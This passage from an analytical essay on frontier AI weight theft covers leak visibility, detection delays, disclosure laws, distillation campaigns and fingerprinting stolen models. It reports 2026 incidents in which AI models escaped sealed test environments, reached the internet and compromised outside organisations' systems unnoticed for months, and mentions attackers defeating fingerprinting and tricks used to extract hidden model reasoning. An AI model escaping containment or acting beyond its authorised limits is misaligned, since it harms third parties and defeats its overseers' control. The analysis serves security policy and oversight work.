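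Model 2 may avoid some, but not all, of this exposure. RAND lists five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, a public service, and installation at another organisation. An internal model can skip the last two, but its weights still need protection in the other three. Anthropic also hasn't said whose machines Model 2 runs on.

However valuable a model is, a promise can't prevent copying, one leaker is enough, and the developer can't recall a copy. But the model's value greatly affects how carefully the developer chooses who holds the weights, how much it spends protecting them, who tries to steal them, and whether a successful thief publishes them. We can therefore use the public leaks to infer with some confidence how a frontier model might leak, but not how often. Two language models leaked in eleven months of 2023 and 2024, which doesn't imply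 that closed frontier models leak at a similar rate, or that states steal them at any particular rate.

### What LLaMA and Miqu each support

A practical way to use a leak is to write down the strongest claim it supports about a closed frontier lab, then check whether that claim relies on anything the leak didn't involve.

The LLaMA leak is good evidence that if a closed frontier lab let many outsiders download its weights in return for accepting a licence, the weights would probably become public and the lab could not get them back. Such a release would share the features that caused the LLaMA leak, namely many holders, freely copyable files and reliance on trust. The claim is conditional because closed labs don't normally distribute their weights this way. The "probably" is a judgement based on the number of holders, since a single case can't establish a rate.

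The fact that an anonymous 4chan user obtained Meta's LLaMA weights does not show that Chinese intelligence could obtain OpenAI's. The change of attacker matters little, since a state could have obtained LLaMA too. But Meta handed out download links for LLaMA, and the conclusion would need evidence that OpenAI does the same or has some other weakness that would be as useful to a spy.

The Miqu leak supports a claim with fewer conditions. If a closed frontier lab lets a customer hold a copy of its weights, their security depends on every customer employee who can copy them, however well the lab guards its own systems. This applies even if the lab has few customers and the model is new. Whether it also applies to a cloud provider depends on whether the provider's staff can copy the weights, as the customer's employee could.

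The employee who leaked Miqu already had the files, so the leak doesn't show that frontier labs can't keep their best weights secret. Miqu's benchmark scores were close to GPT-4's, but they measure how good the model was, not how hard it was to take. A lab that has never given its weights to a customer might have terrible security, but Miqu would be no evidence of it.

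## Estimating how often a theft would become public

The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became public because the people who leaked them put the files online. A covert theft becomes public only if someone other than the thief finds out and talks. *Visibility*, written *v*, is the probability that a past theft is publicly known by now. Nobody can measure *v* directly for covert thefts, because that would require a list of the ones that stayed hidden. But we can identify the steps by which a theft becomes public and look at how each has gone in known cases.

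### Four steps and a shortcut

A covert theft becomes public if four things happen in order:

1. Someone other than the thief detects that something is wrong, such as a break-in or an odd transfer of data.
2. Investigators recognise that the intruder copied model weights, and not only emails or source code.
3. The developer or a government discloses the theft, or someone who knows about it tells a journalist.
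4. Outsiders believe the report.

*v* = detected × recognised × disclosed × believed

Each factor is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened, so the factors can be multiplied even if the steps influence one another. The product shrinks quickly, so *v* is only 24% if each step has a 70% chance.

A thief who publishes the weights skips the first three steps. If the thief publishes with probability *q*, and people accept the files as genuine, then

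*v* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × (detected × recognised × disclosed × believed)

The probability that a theft becomes public, *q*, was 1 for whoever posted LLaMA on 4chan, but it is close to zero for an intelligence service. Even so, intelligence services sometimes lose material they meant to keep secret. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency.

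Different thieves can have very different visibility. The percentages below are invented.

| Thief | Publishes | Detected | Recognised | Disclosed | Believed | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who wants to share the model | 100% | – | – | – | – | 100% |
| Employee who takes the weights to a rival | 0% | 60% | 80% | 70% | 95% | 32% |
| State in a hurry | 0% | 70% | 70% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
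| Patient state | 0% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 80% | 6% |

With the numbers in the last row, a law requiring disclosure of every recognised theft would raise *v* only from 6% to 14%, because most thefts would not get past the first two steps.

### How hidden thefts distort the record

Suppose that five thefts take place over some years. An amateur commits one and posts the files, so *v* is 1. States commit the other four, each with a *v* of 0.05. The expected number of public cases is

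1 + (4 × 0.05) = 1.2

The amateur committed 20% of the thefts but accounts for 83% (1 ÷ 1.2) of the expected public cases. The chance that all four state thefts stay hidden is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the public would most likely see only the amateur's leak. An analyst with only that record might well advise AI companies to focus on careless partners and ignore spies.

These numbers are illustrative too, and the result depends heavily on the assumed 0.05 chance that a state theft becomes public. If that chance were 0.5, the expected number of public cases would be three, and only a third of them would be the amateur's. The example also doesn't show that any state theft has occurred, since one amateur leak and no state thefts would produce the same public record.

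Estimating *v* from past cases is subject to the same selection effect, because every case available for study got through all the steps. Such cases can show how long the steps take and how close they came to failing, but not what share of thefts gets through.

### Noticing an intruder

A developer can overlook evidence that it already has. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown vulnerability. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, CFO Dive reported, and found that three Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's testing environment and compromised the systems of three outside organisations. The Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) pointed out in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for roughly three months. He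 saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Nobody stole weights in these incidents, which happened outside Anthropic's own systems. They are relevant because nobody looked at the transcripts for three months, until another company made an announcement, even though the transcripts recorded what the models did and a spy would leave no such record. But Anthropic probably watches its weights more closely than it watched outside tests. In the months from April, it cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and expanded its monitoring of individual machines. Outsiders can't tell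 how much these changes improve the odds of detecting a theft.

In other industries, reported figures for how long intruders go unnoticed vary widely. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported a median of 11 days for the cases it investigated in 2024, and its figures for neighbouring years are similar. In September 2025, Google described a suspected Chinese espionage campaign called Brickstorm, in which intruders had stayed in the networks of their victims, including technology companies, for 393 days on average. Mandiant's median is much lower partly because it includes attacks by ransomware gangs, who reveal themselves to demand payment. Brickstorm is the better comparison for a state trying to steal model weights. Even 393 days may be too low for espionage in general, because the average excludes intrusions that nobody ever finds.

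Sella Nevo directs RAND's Meselson Center and led the 2024 study of weight security. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Nevo argues that keeping out a determined and well-funded attacker must be extremely hard, since Iran's secret nuclear programme and most US national security agencies have failed to do it. One example is the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and is attributed by investigators to Russian foreign intelligence. The attackers hid a back door in software updates that 18,000 organisations installed, then chose more than 200 of these for closer attention, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and the security firm FireEye. The attack went undetected for about 14 months.

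Nevo's argument is about prevention, but SolarWinds is at least as relevant to detection. If a firm that specializes in finding intruders can miss one in its own network, an AI company can too. The comparison has limits, though. A government department has a vast network with many users, and a spy there may want only a few megabytes of email. An AI company can concentrate on the few places that hold its weights and watch for very large transfers.

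The discovery of SolarWinds shows that state operations can become public, which is a fair reason not to set *v* at zero. But that single discovery exposed more than 200 victims, which suggests that break-ins from the same campaign tend to become public together or stay hidden together. If all four state thefts in the example used the same back door and would become public together, the chance that none is public would be 95%, not 81%.

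Fast, noisy attacks are also easier to detect. On 24 November 2026, The New York Times revealed that hackers had got into a system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, confirmed the breach. By early December, US officials thought that hackers tied to China were most likely responsible, and probably for breaches at the FBI and the Agriculture Department as well, according to Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*. The hackers used Artex, an AI tool that typically bombards its targets with attacks on known flaws. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that makes hacking tools, said that such speed makes the attacks less stealthy. A more patient team might have been in the same networks without making the news.

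A government might also detect a theft that the developer missed, for example by spying on the thief or noticing signs of the stolen weights in the thief's own models. Former officials doubt that the United States is well prepared for this. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told a July hearing that counterterrorism had for years drawn resources away from tracking Chinese attempts to place people in American firms.

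### Working out what the intruder took

An organization can detect an intruder without learning what the intruder copied. Nevo said that after the SolarWinds hack, it was clear which networks the attackers had entered and that they had taken a great deal, but not exactly what they had taken. Governments tend to classify such details, and companies often play them down.

The size of the weights should make a theft easier for the company to detect, provided it still has its traffic logs. If it deletes logs after six months and finds an intruder fourteen months after the break-in, it may never learn whether the intruder copied the weights out during the first eight months.

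People can also see a warning sign without understanding it. According to Casar, OpenAI's report on its 2026 incident acknowledges that an internal team saw the models' unauthorised communication in late May, but nobody escalated its significance. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July.

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to April 2023, according to trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Meanwhile, he was negotiating to become technology chief of one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. According to the 2024 indictment, Google learned in late December 2023 that Ding had presented the company he founded at an investor conference in Beijing. Google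 then searched his network history and found the uploads, about nineteen months after they began.

Google's own records had contained the evidence, but the company had lacked a reason to look. A thief who avoided investor conferences would have given it less reason. The trial judge considered Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Weights would have been harder to move unnoticed than documents, but if a feeble theft by an employee could go unnoticed for that long, the detection rate for competent thefts is unlikely to be high.

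### From the company to the public

The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging is the best-documented case of an AI company choosing not to disclose a breach publicly. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an employee forum, and executives told the staff at an all-hands meeting in April. The public found out in July 2024 from a New York Times article, carried by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which cited two people who knew about the incident. They said the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

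The executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Given that belief, they didn't see a threat to national security, and the company didn't tell the FBI or other law enforcement.

The first reason would also apply to a theft of weights, which needn't involve any customer data. The second would depend on an early guess about who the thief was, and a state can make its hackers look like private criminals. OpenAI might well treat stolen weights more seriously than stolen messages. But the message theft stayed out of the press for about fifteen months after staff heard about it at an all-hands meeting, so a theft known only to a small security team could stay secret much longer.

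Companies have other reasons to stay silent. An announcement can frighten customers, give plaintiffs material for a lawsuit and reveal to the thief how much investigators know. It can also deter investors, which matters to OpenAI and Anthropic. CFO Dive reported that both filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public. Governments may also stay silent to protect the source that told them about the theft.

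A company may also want to disclose a theft to warn others, get help from the authorities or give its own account before a journalist does. Anthropic published its evaluation incidents on 30 July 2026, a week after starting its review, although they were embarrassing. Anthropic and OpenAI have also publicly complained that Chinese firms distil their models. Those complaints count against the idea that AI companies hide every foreign attack, though it is easier for a company to admit that somebody misused a public service than that somebody copied its most valuable files.

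### What it takes to be believed

People may accept a report that a theft happened but not that a state was behind it, and that distinction changed the outcome of the Ding case. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Anyone who had classified the case as state espionage should have reclassified it then. The theft convictions stand for now, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

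A simpler problem, illustrated by the CIA breach, is that *v* depends on the standard of proof. The headline on The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* called the systems classified, but the source who spoke to Starks said that the hack involved no classified networks or information. Reuters, which wrote the article, said it could not independently verify the original report. If a newspaper cited anonymous officials saying that China had "most likely" stolen a frontier model, some people compiling lists of thefts would include the case and others would wait for confirmation. The value of *v* is therefore lower for "confirmed state theft" than for "credible report of a theft".

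### Delays

Even a theft that will eventually come out can stay hidden for years.

| Case | Began | Victim noticed | Became public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | 2019 | December 2020 | December 2020 | A victim announced it |
| Ding's copying at Google | May 2022 | December 2023 | March 2024 | Arrest |
| OpenAI's messaging system | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 | Insiders told a newspaper |
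| Anthropic's evaluation incidents | April 2026 | Late July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Company statement |
| CIA and ODNI system | Not public | Not public | 24 November 2026 | Newspaper report |

So *v* is lowest for recent thefts, and therefore for thefts of the newest and most valuable models. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 6% of patient state thefts eventually become public, that half of those do so within 18 months, and that the rate of discovery stays constant. Only about 21% of the eventual discoveries will have happened after six months, so *v* is just over 1% for a six-month-old theft, compared with 4.5% for a three-year-old one. An analyst in December 2026 should therefore give much less weight to the absence of reported thefts for models trained that year than for GPT-4.

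### What the law requires

Few of the new rules on AI incidents would make a quiet theft of weights public. The table lists the main rules that could apply.

| Rule | Does it cover a quiet theft of weights? | Who gets the report, and when? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Only if the theft results in death or injury | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | No, apart from anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
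| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, to take effect in 2027 | Broadly the same test as California's, after amendments | State authorities, within 72 hours | No general duty to publish incident reports |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Yes, it names the exfiltration of weights as a serious breach | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, within five days of the company becoming aware | No general duty to publish incident reports |
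| US securities rules for listed companies | Only if the incident is material to investors | Public filing, within four business days of the company deciding that it is material | Yes |

California's law requires developers to report unauthorised access to model weights, or their exfiltration, only if it results in death or injury. That condition excludes most of what a spy would do. A state that copied a model and studied it in private would hurt nobody in the short run, so the clause would not require the developer to report the theft. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models, which may make it riskier to flatly deny a known theft than to say nothing about it.

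The EU code has the strongest reporting requirement. It is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta declined. A signatory that discovered a theft would have to tell the AI Office within days, even if the thief had done nothing with the weights. This wouldn't put the case in the public record, but more people would know about it, and any of them might talk to a journalist.

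Only the securities rules lead directly to publication. They already apply to Google's parent company, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and will apply to OpenAI and Anthropic once those companies are listed in the United States. But each company decides whether an incident is material, and the US Attorney General can approve a delay on national security grounds. The government might ask for a delay if a state were suspected of stealing a frontier model.

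All four rules depend on the company knowing what happened, so they can improve the third step but not the first two. The federal government doesn't seem to know what companies would do voluntarily. In April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine AI companies whether they had a policy for notifying the government if someone linked to China or another foreign power copied their weights. They asked any company without one to explain why (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026).

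### Ro Khanna's request for a list of attempts

Around 1 October 2026, Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked leading AI companies for data on all known attempts by hostile actors to obtain their weights, and for details of their defences. CFi.CN's *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, reports that the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. According to the committee's Democrats, a witness from the America First Policy Institute said at one of its hearings that the US could not safeguard its model weights if the party decided to steal them.

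No company seems to have published an answer by early December. The companies may never answer in full, since a letter from one member of Congress doesn't compel a reply. When Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents in August, each company sent only some of the information requested, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Casar said the questions Anthropic left open included whether it had told any government body about cases where its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits.

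Any published answers to Khanna's letter will need careful reading, because he asked about *known* attempts. A company that reports none may not have been targeted, or it may be bad at detecting attempts. Given how many operations RAND thinks the top cyber powers can mount each year, a frontier developer that had never seen a serious attempt would be more worrying than one that reported many failed ones. The answers would be more useful if they included when each attempt began, when it was noticed, and whether the company discovered it or was told by someone else.

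With that last detail, Congress could also estimate how many attempts the company had missed. The method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then checking how many in a second catch are marked. Suppose a company knows of 20 attempts on its weights, US intelligence independently knows of 10, and five are on both lists. The company has found half of the attempts known to intelligence. If it found half of all attempts, there were about 40, and it missed about 20. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an attempt more likely to be on the other. But clumsy attempts are likely to be on both lists and the stealthiest on neither, so the true number would probably be higher.

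## Looking for signs that a state holds stolen weights

A thief's later actions can also reveal a theft, and the strongest version of the reassuring reading depends on this. A government that stole a frontier model would want to use it, perhaps to plan cyberattacks, speed up its own AI research or help its companies compete. Using the model would involve more people than stealing it did, and would leave more traces. Rival developers, benchmark companies, government testers and foreign spies are all looking for such traces. Chinese companies, which American officials worry about most, publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can examine them. Yet nobody has publicly identified a stolen frontier model in use. Chinese companies also put great effort into collecting answers from American models in 2026, though they could have generated those answers themselves if they had the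 weights.

The strength of this argument depends on whether each sign is more likely to appear after a theft than without one. The evidence for the Numbat upload needs the same test.

### A rival that catches up too quickly

A company that received stolen weights could release a lightly altered copy or train its own model on unlimited answers from the stolen one. Either would make its benchmark scores jump. Anyone can see a jump in published scores, but only independent testing can show how much the model has really improved.

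Two such jumps came in July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, with benchmarks that placed it second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that American officials and AI companies responded by accusing Chinese firms of distillation. British and American government testers then found Kimi K3's hacking abilities significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), so there was no jump in hacking ability to explain.

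*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones on sale. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed.

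A well-funded developer can evidently get within three months of the frontier without stealing weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and nobody thinks Meta stole it. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Distillation helps, but in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) doubted that it was the main reason Chinese companies keep up and warned against assuming that their advances rest solely on theft.

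The size of the gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, puts it at four months on average since January 2026, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer gap for hacking. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. An analyst who wants to find a sudden jump or a comfortable lag can probably find a benchmark that shows it.

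A lag is equally weak evidence that nothing was stolen. A company that obtained a model on its release day and spent three months disguising it would launch three months behind, as would a company that spent those months distilling it. If a state kept its copy secret, the theft would not change the lag.

If a rival matched a model that outsiders had never been able to use, that would be stronger evidence of theft, because nobody can distil a model they can't query. Something like this seemed to happen in September 2026, when an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, apparently GLM-5.3, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release only five months earlier, as the House Homeland Security Committee recounted in November.

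But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) documents an explanation that involves no stolen weights. It reports that Zhipu turned public records of software flaws into hacking exercises, collected solutions from another American company's top model, and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. Theft would have been harder to dismiss if Zhipu had matched Mythos Preview within days.

### Recognising a copy

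If a thief offers the stolen model to the public, someone may recognise it. *Stemma* (2026) presents a test that requires only questioning the suspect model. It checks the answers for fine-grained patterns that derived models often inherit from the original and that independently trained models are less likely to reproduce. Banerjee suggests in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that developers could also prepare for a theft by training a model to react to a secret phrase, which they could later try on a suspected copy.

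Failing to find a copy of stolen weights is weak evidence that none exists, because a careful thief can make a copy hard to recognize. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) lists common ways to hide a model's origin while keeping most of its abilities, including further training, removing some of the parameters and rearranging the rest. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) tested existing recognition methods against attackers who knew how the methods worked. The attackers defeated most of the methods almost every time, with little loss in the model's quality.

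Similarities between models can also raise false alarms. *TokenPrint* (2026) shows that answers can reveal how closely two models are related but cannot reliably establish where a model came from. A distilled model may also resemble its teacher. Other models resemble each other because of openly disclosed reuse. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* notes that, according to public documents, some of Nvidia's Nemotron models contain weights from Alibaba's Qwen.

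In 2025 an analysis published under the name HonestAGI pointed to strong similarities between the parameters of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and a Qwen model. According to The Decoder, Huawei replied that it had trained Pangu from scratch, and the analysis was deleted from GitHub. Even if HonestAGI was right, Huawei would not have stolen secret weights, because Alibaba had already published Qwen's.

Anthropic found that Moonshot was secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Anyone whose test questions were forwarded could have found a perfect match with Claude and mistaken it for evidence that Moonshot had stolen Claude's weights. An outsider can avoid this mistake by downloading Kimi and testing it on a separate machine. Anthropic can check whether the test questions appear in its logs.

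A match between the weights themselves would be far stronger evidence. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so there would be almost no innocent explanation for finding them in a rival's model. But the comparison requires both models' weights. Outsiders don't have Claude's, and Anthropic would need access to the suspect's. The comparison would work best against a company careless enough to publish a stolen model. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to do that, because getting caught would damage its diplomatic relations.

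### Defectors, courts and intelligence agencies

People who work for the thief may also reveal the theft. In 1981 and 1982 the KGB officer Vladimir Vetrov gave French intelligence thousands of documents about the Soviet Union's theft of Western technology. Western governments knew about the programme for years before the public did, and they could likewise know about stolen weights long before the public does.

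Documents from a defector would be strong evidence, but a defector without them might be exaggerating to win asylum or money. A court case tests the evidence more thoroughly, but it may prove a theft without proving a state's role, as Linwei Ding's case did.

Intelligence agencies are the most likely to know whether a state holds stolen weights, so the exact wording of their statements matters. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described the groups as "cracking into" American networks to extract frontier models, which sounds like weight theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) linked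 the same memo to distillation.

The most detailed official accusation so far followed on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international brand). The agencies listed the models that each firm had targeted and said distillation was at the core of how these firms build their own models. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

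Agencies that were willing to name firms and models publicly did not accuse anyone of stealing weights, which is some evidence against theft. The House committee, which received classified briefings, also wrote in its public findings that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. But an agency may stay silent to protect a source, and the committee's report has a classified annex that outsiders can't read.

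### If they had the weights, why collect outputs?

The distillation campaigns are the best evidence for the reassuring reading, because a company with stolen weights should have had less need for them. The daily averages below show the scale of the campaigns and are calculated from the totals in Anthropic's September report.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
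| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax of acquiring exchanges through resellers or a disguised proxy service. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company has lobbied for a crackdown on distillation, but the American agencies make broadly the same accusation.

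The firms particularly wanted the private reasoning Claude does before answering, which Anthropic tries to keep hidden. One firm tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting this reasoning, and then used the successful tricks in a larger campaign. Alibaba ran thousands of fraudulent accounts and switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Someone who holds a model's weights can read its reasoning directly, without tricks or fake accounts.

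The behaviour of Moonshot and DeepSeek is even harder to reconcile with possession of the weights. In ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests, most of them to Claude Opus. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese army, had uploaded surveillance records of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and the data went to an American company. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers who were building a case management system for Chinese police. A firm with its own copy of Opus could have avoided exposing its customers' data in this way.

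These firms probably did not have the weights of the Opus models they were distilling. The argument is much weaker for concluding that China's government had no stolen weights.

A state that stole a model's weights might not share them with its companies. If China's Ministry of State Security stole a model, giving it to Alibaba would mean trusting many engineers to keep the secret, and outsiders might recognise the model in one of Alibaba's public releases. The ministry might well let Alibaba carry on distilling, and the company's distillation campaigns would look the same as if nothing had been stolen.

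Stolen weights also become outdated quickly. The firms targeted a series of models, including Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and a stolen copy of one lacks the improvements in the next. Going by Raschka's figures, a free model will match a stolen one within about two to six months. A company might therefore keep collecting outputs from newer models even if it already had an older model's weights.

Distillation is cheap, and it is easier to defend legally than theft. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that it was uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation. Breaking into a company to copy its weights is much more clearly illegal. The American think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation also leaves China's scarce chips free for other work, because the answers come from American computers.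 Even a company that had a copy of Claude's weights would therefore have a reason to forward requests to Claude.

The most serious limitation is that all the campaigns targeted models on general sale. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. A state would have the most reason to steal models like these, because it can't easily distill them instead, and the campaigns give no information about them.

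Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% probability that Alibaba holds the weights of Opus 4.7, and thinks Alibaba would run such a campaign with 90% probability if it didn't have them and 20% if it did. Seeing the campaign lowers the 10% to about 2.4%. Suppose the analyst also starts with a 10% probability that Chinese intelligence holds Mythos Preview. Alibaba's campaign is almost equally likely either way, say 90% if Chinese intelligence doesn't have the weights and 85% if it does, so the probability only falls to 9.5%.

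### What a state would gain

A state can already use frontier models through fake accounts, but the developer may see what it does. A Russian espionage group used Claude to run phishing campaigns and to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. This let Anthropic describe the group's tools and methods and identify more than 20 of its targets. The group could have kept its work private by running an open model on its own machines, but that model would have been weaker. Stolen weights would have given it the same privacy with the strongest model.

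Stealing a model already on sale gives the thief a real but short-lived advantage, because free models follow within months. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could erase potentially years of technological advantage, which is hard to reconcile with that timing. Banerjee doubts that a thief would make much money either, since a country with fewer chips could not undercut the original developer's prices.

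A state has more reason to steal an unreleased model than a released one. Lohn observed in April that if China wanted to know what Mythos could do, it would have to steal the model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* adds that an internal model built to automate AI research could help Chinese developers make the next generation of models. A thief might gain years of progress that way.

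Lohn nevertheless said that China's incentives to steal weights were mixed. American companies compete to build the most capable model, while Chinese companies mainly compete to get theirs used as widely as possible, and a cheap, adequate model is enough for that. Beijing also distrusts foreign models, partly because their makers could have planted hidden triggers in them. And a spy who got into an AI company might rather take its list of thousands of undisclosed software flaws than its weights. Lohn said that China had only limited motives to steal AI until recently, but that this was changing as the models became useful for hacking.

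If that is right, the lack of signs from earlier years may mean that states weren't interested in stealing weights then. A state might also be saving its best operation for a more valuable model. Banerjee suggests that a thief may get only "one chance" before developers tighten their security, but wouldn't be surprised if there were many chances.

Computing power limits what a thief can do with stolen weights, but some uses need too little of it to be noticed. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Ten Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, could just about hold them, and two ordinary eight-chip servers would leave some memory for running the model. Two such servers would go unnoticed in almost any government data centre and could run the model for a team of hackers.

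Replacing Alibaba's campaign with a stolen model would take much more hardware. At its peak, the campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, that would be almost 70,000 tokens a second, far more than two servers could produce with such a large model. A state short of chips therefore has a practical reason to reserve a stolen model for a few secret users, and outsiders are least likely to notice that use.

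Anthropic made a similar point in July 2026 about models that China trains itself, saying that the most dangerous one may be built in secret and given only to the army and the security service. The reassuring argument is much weaker for a thief who wants an intelligence tool than for one who wants to compete in the open.

### How much each sign should count

The ratings below are judgements about how far a sign should shift an analyst's view. "Absent" means that people have looked and found nothing.

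| Sign | Who could see it | Main alternative explanations | If present | If absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival comes within a few months of models on sale | Anyone who follows benchmarks | Good research, distillation, flattering benchmarks | Very weak evidence of theft | Very weak evidence against |
| A rival matches an unreleased model almost at once | The developer, government testers | Independent progress, stolen training methods | Moderate | Very weak |
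| A rival's model answers like a closed model | Anyone who can question both | Distillation, forwarded requests, shared training data | Weak | Very weak |
| A rival's weights match a closed model's, or it reacts to a secret phrase | The developer | Almost none for matching weights; for the phrase, forwarded requests | Very strong | Moderate against theft by a company that publishes its models; very weak against secret use by a state |
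| A company distils a model on a large scale | The developer, intelligence agencies | A wish for newer models, a shortage of chips | Moderate evidence *against* that company holding the same model; almost none against a state holding an unreleased one | Very weak evidence of theft, since the developer may have blocked or missed the campaign |
| A defector or court case produces documents | Intelligence agencies, then the public | Forgery, or a thief acting without the state | Strong for theft, weaker for a state's role | Weak |
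| An intelligence agency states that a named group took a named model's weights | The public | A mistake, or political pressure | Strong | Weak, because agencies protect their sources |

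## Calculating what the absence of known theft is worth

Nobody has publicly shown that a state stole a frontier model, and people who looked for a stolen model in use have found none. This is weak evidence about whether a theft has happened, weaker evidence about how often thefts happen, and close to no evidence about how secure a company is. Three calculations show why. Their inputs are invented, so only the method applies to real cases.

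### When silence is evidence

Failing to find something is evidence against a hypothesis if you were more likely to find it with the hypothesis true than with it false. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) argues that the popular saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore often false. In one Sherlock Holmes story, a dog's failure to bark is evidence that no stranger came by, because the dog would probably have barked at one.

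However, a lack of tracks is evidence only if somebody looked for them. A person who stays in a cabin all week will see no bear tracks in the snow whether or not a bear came by. In Stephens's example, a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, and anyone who knows this can no longer treat clean snow as evidence that there was no bear. A covert thief also covers up tracks, but probably misses one now and then. Visibility, *v*, is the chance that a theft leaves a track that somebody finds and reports.

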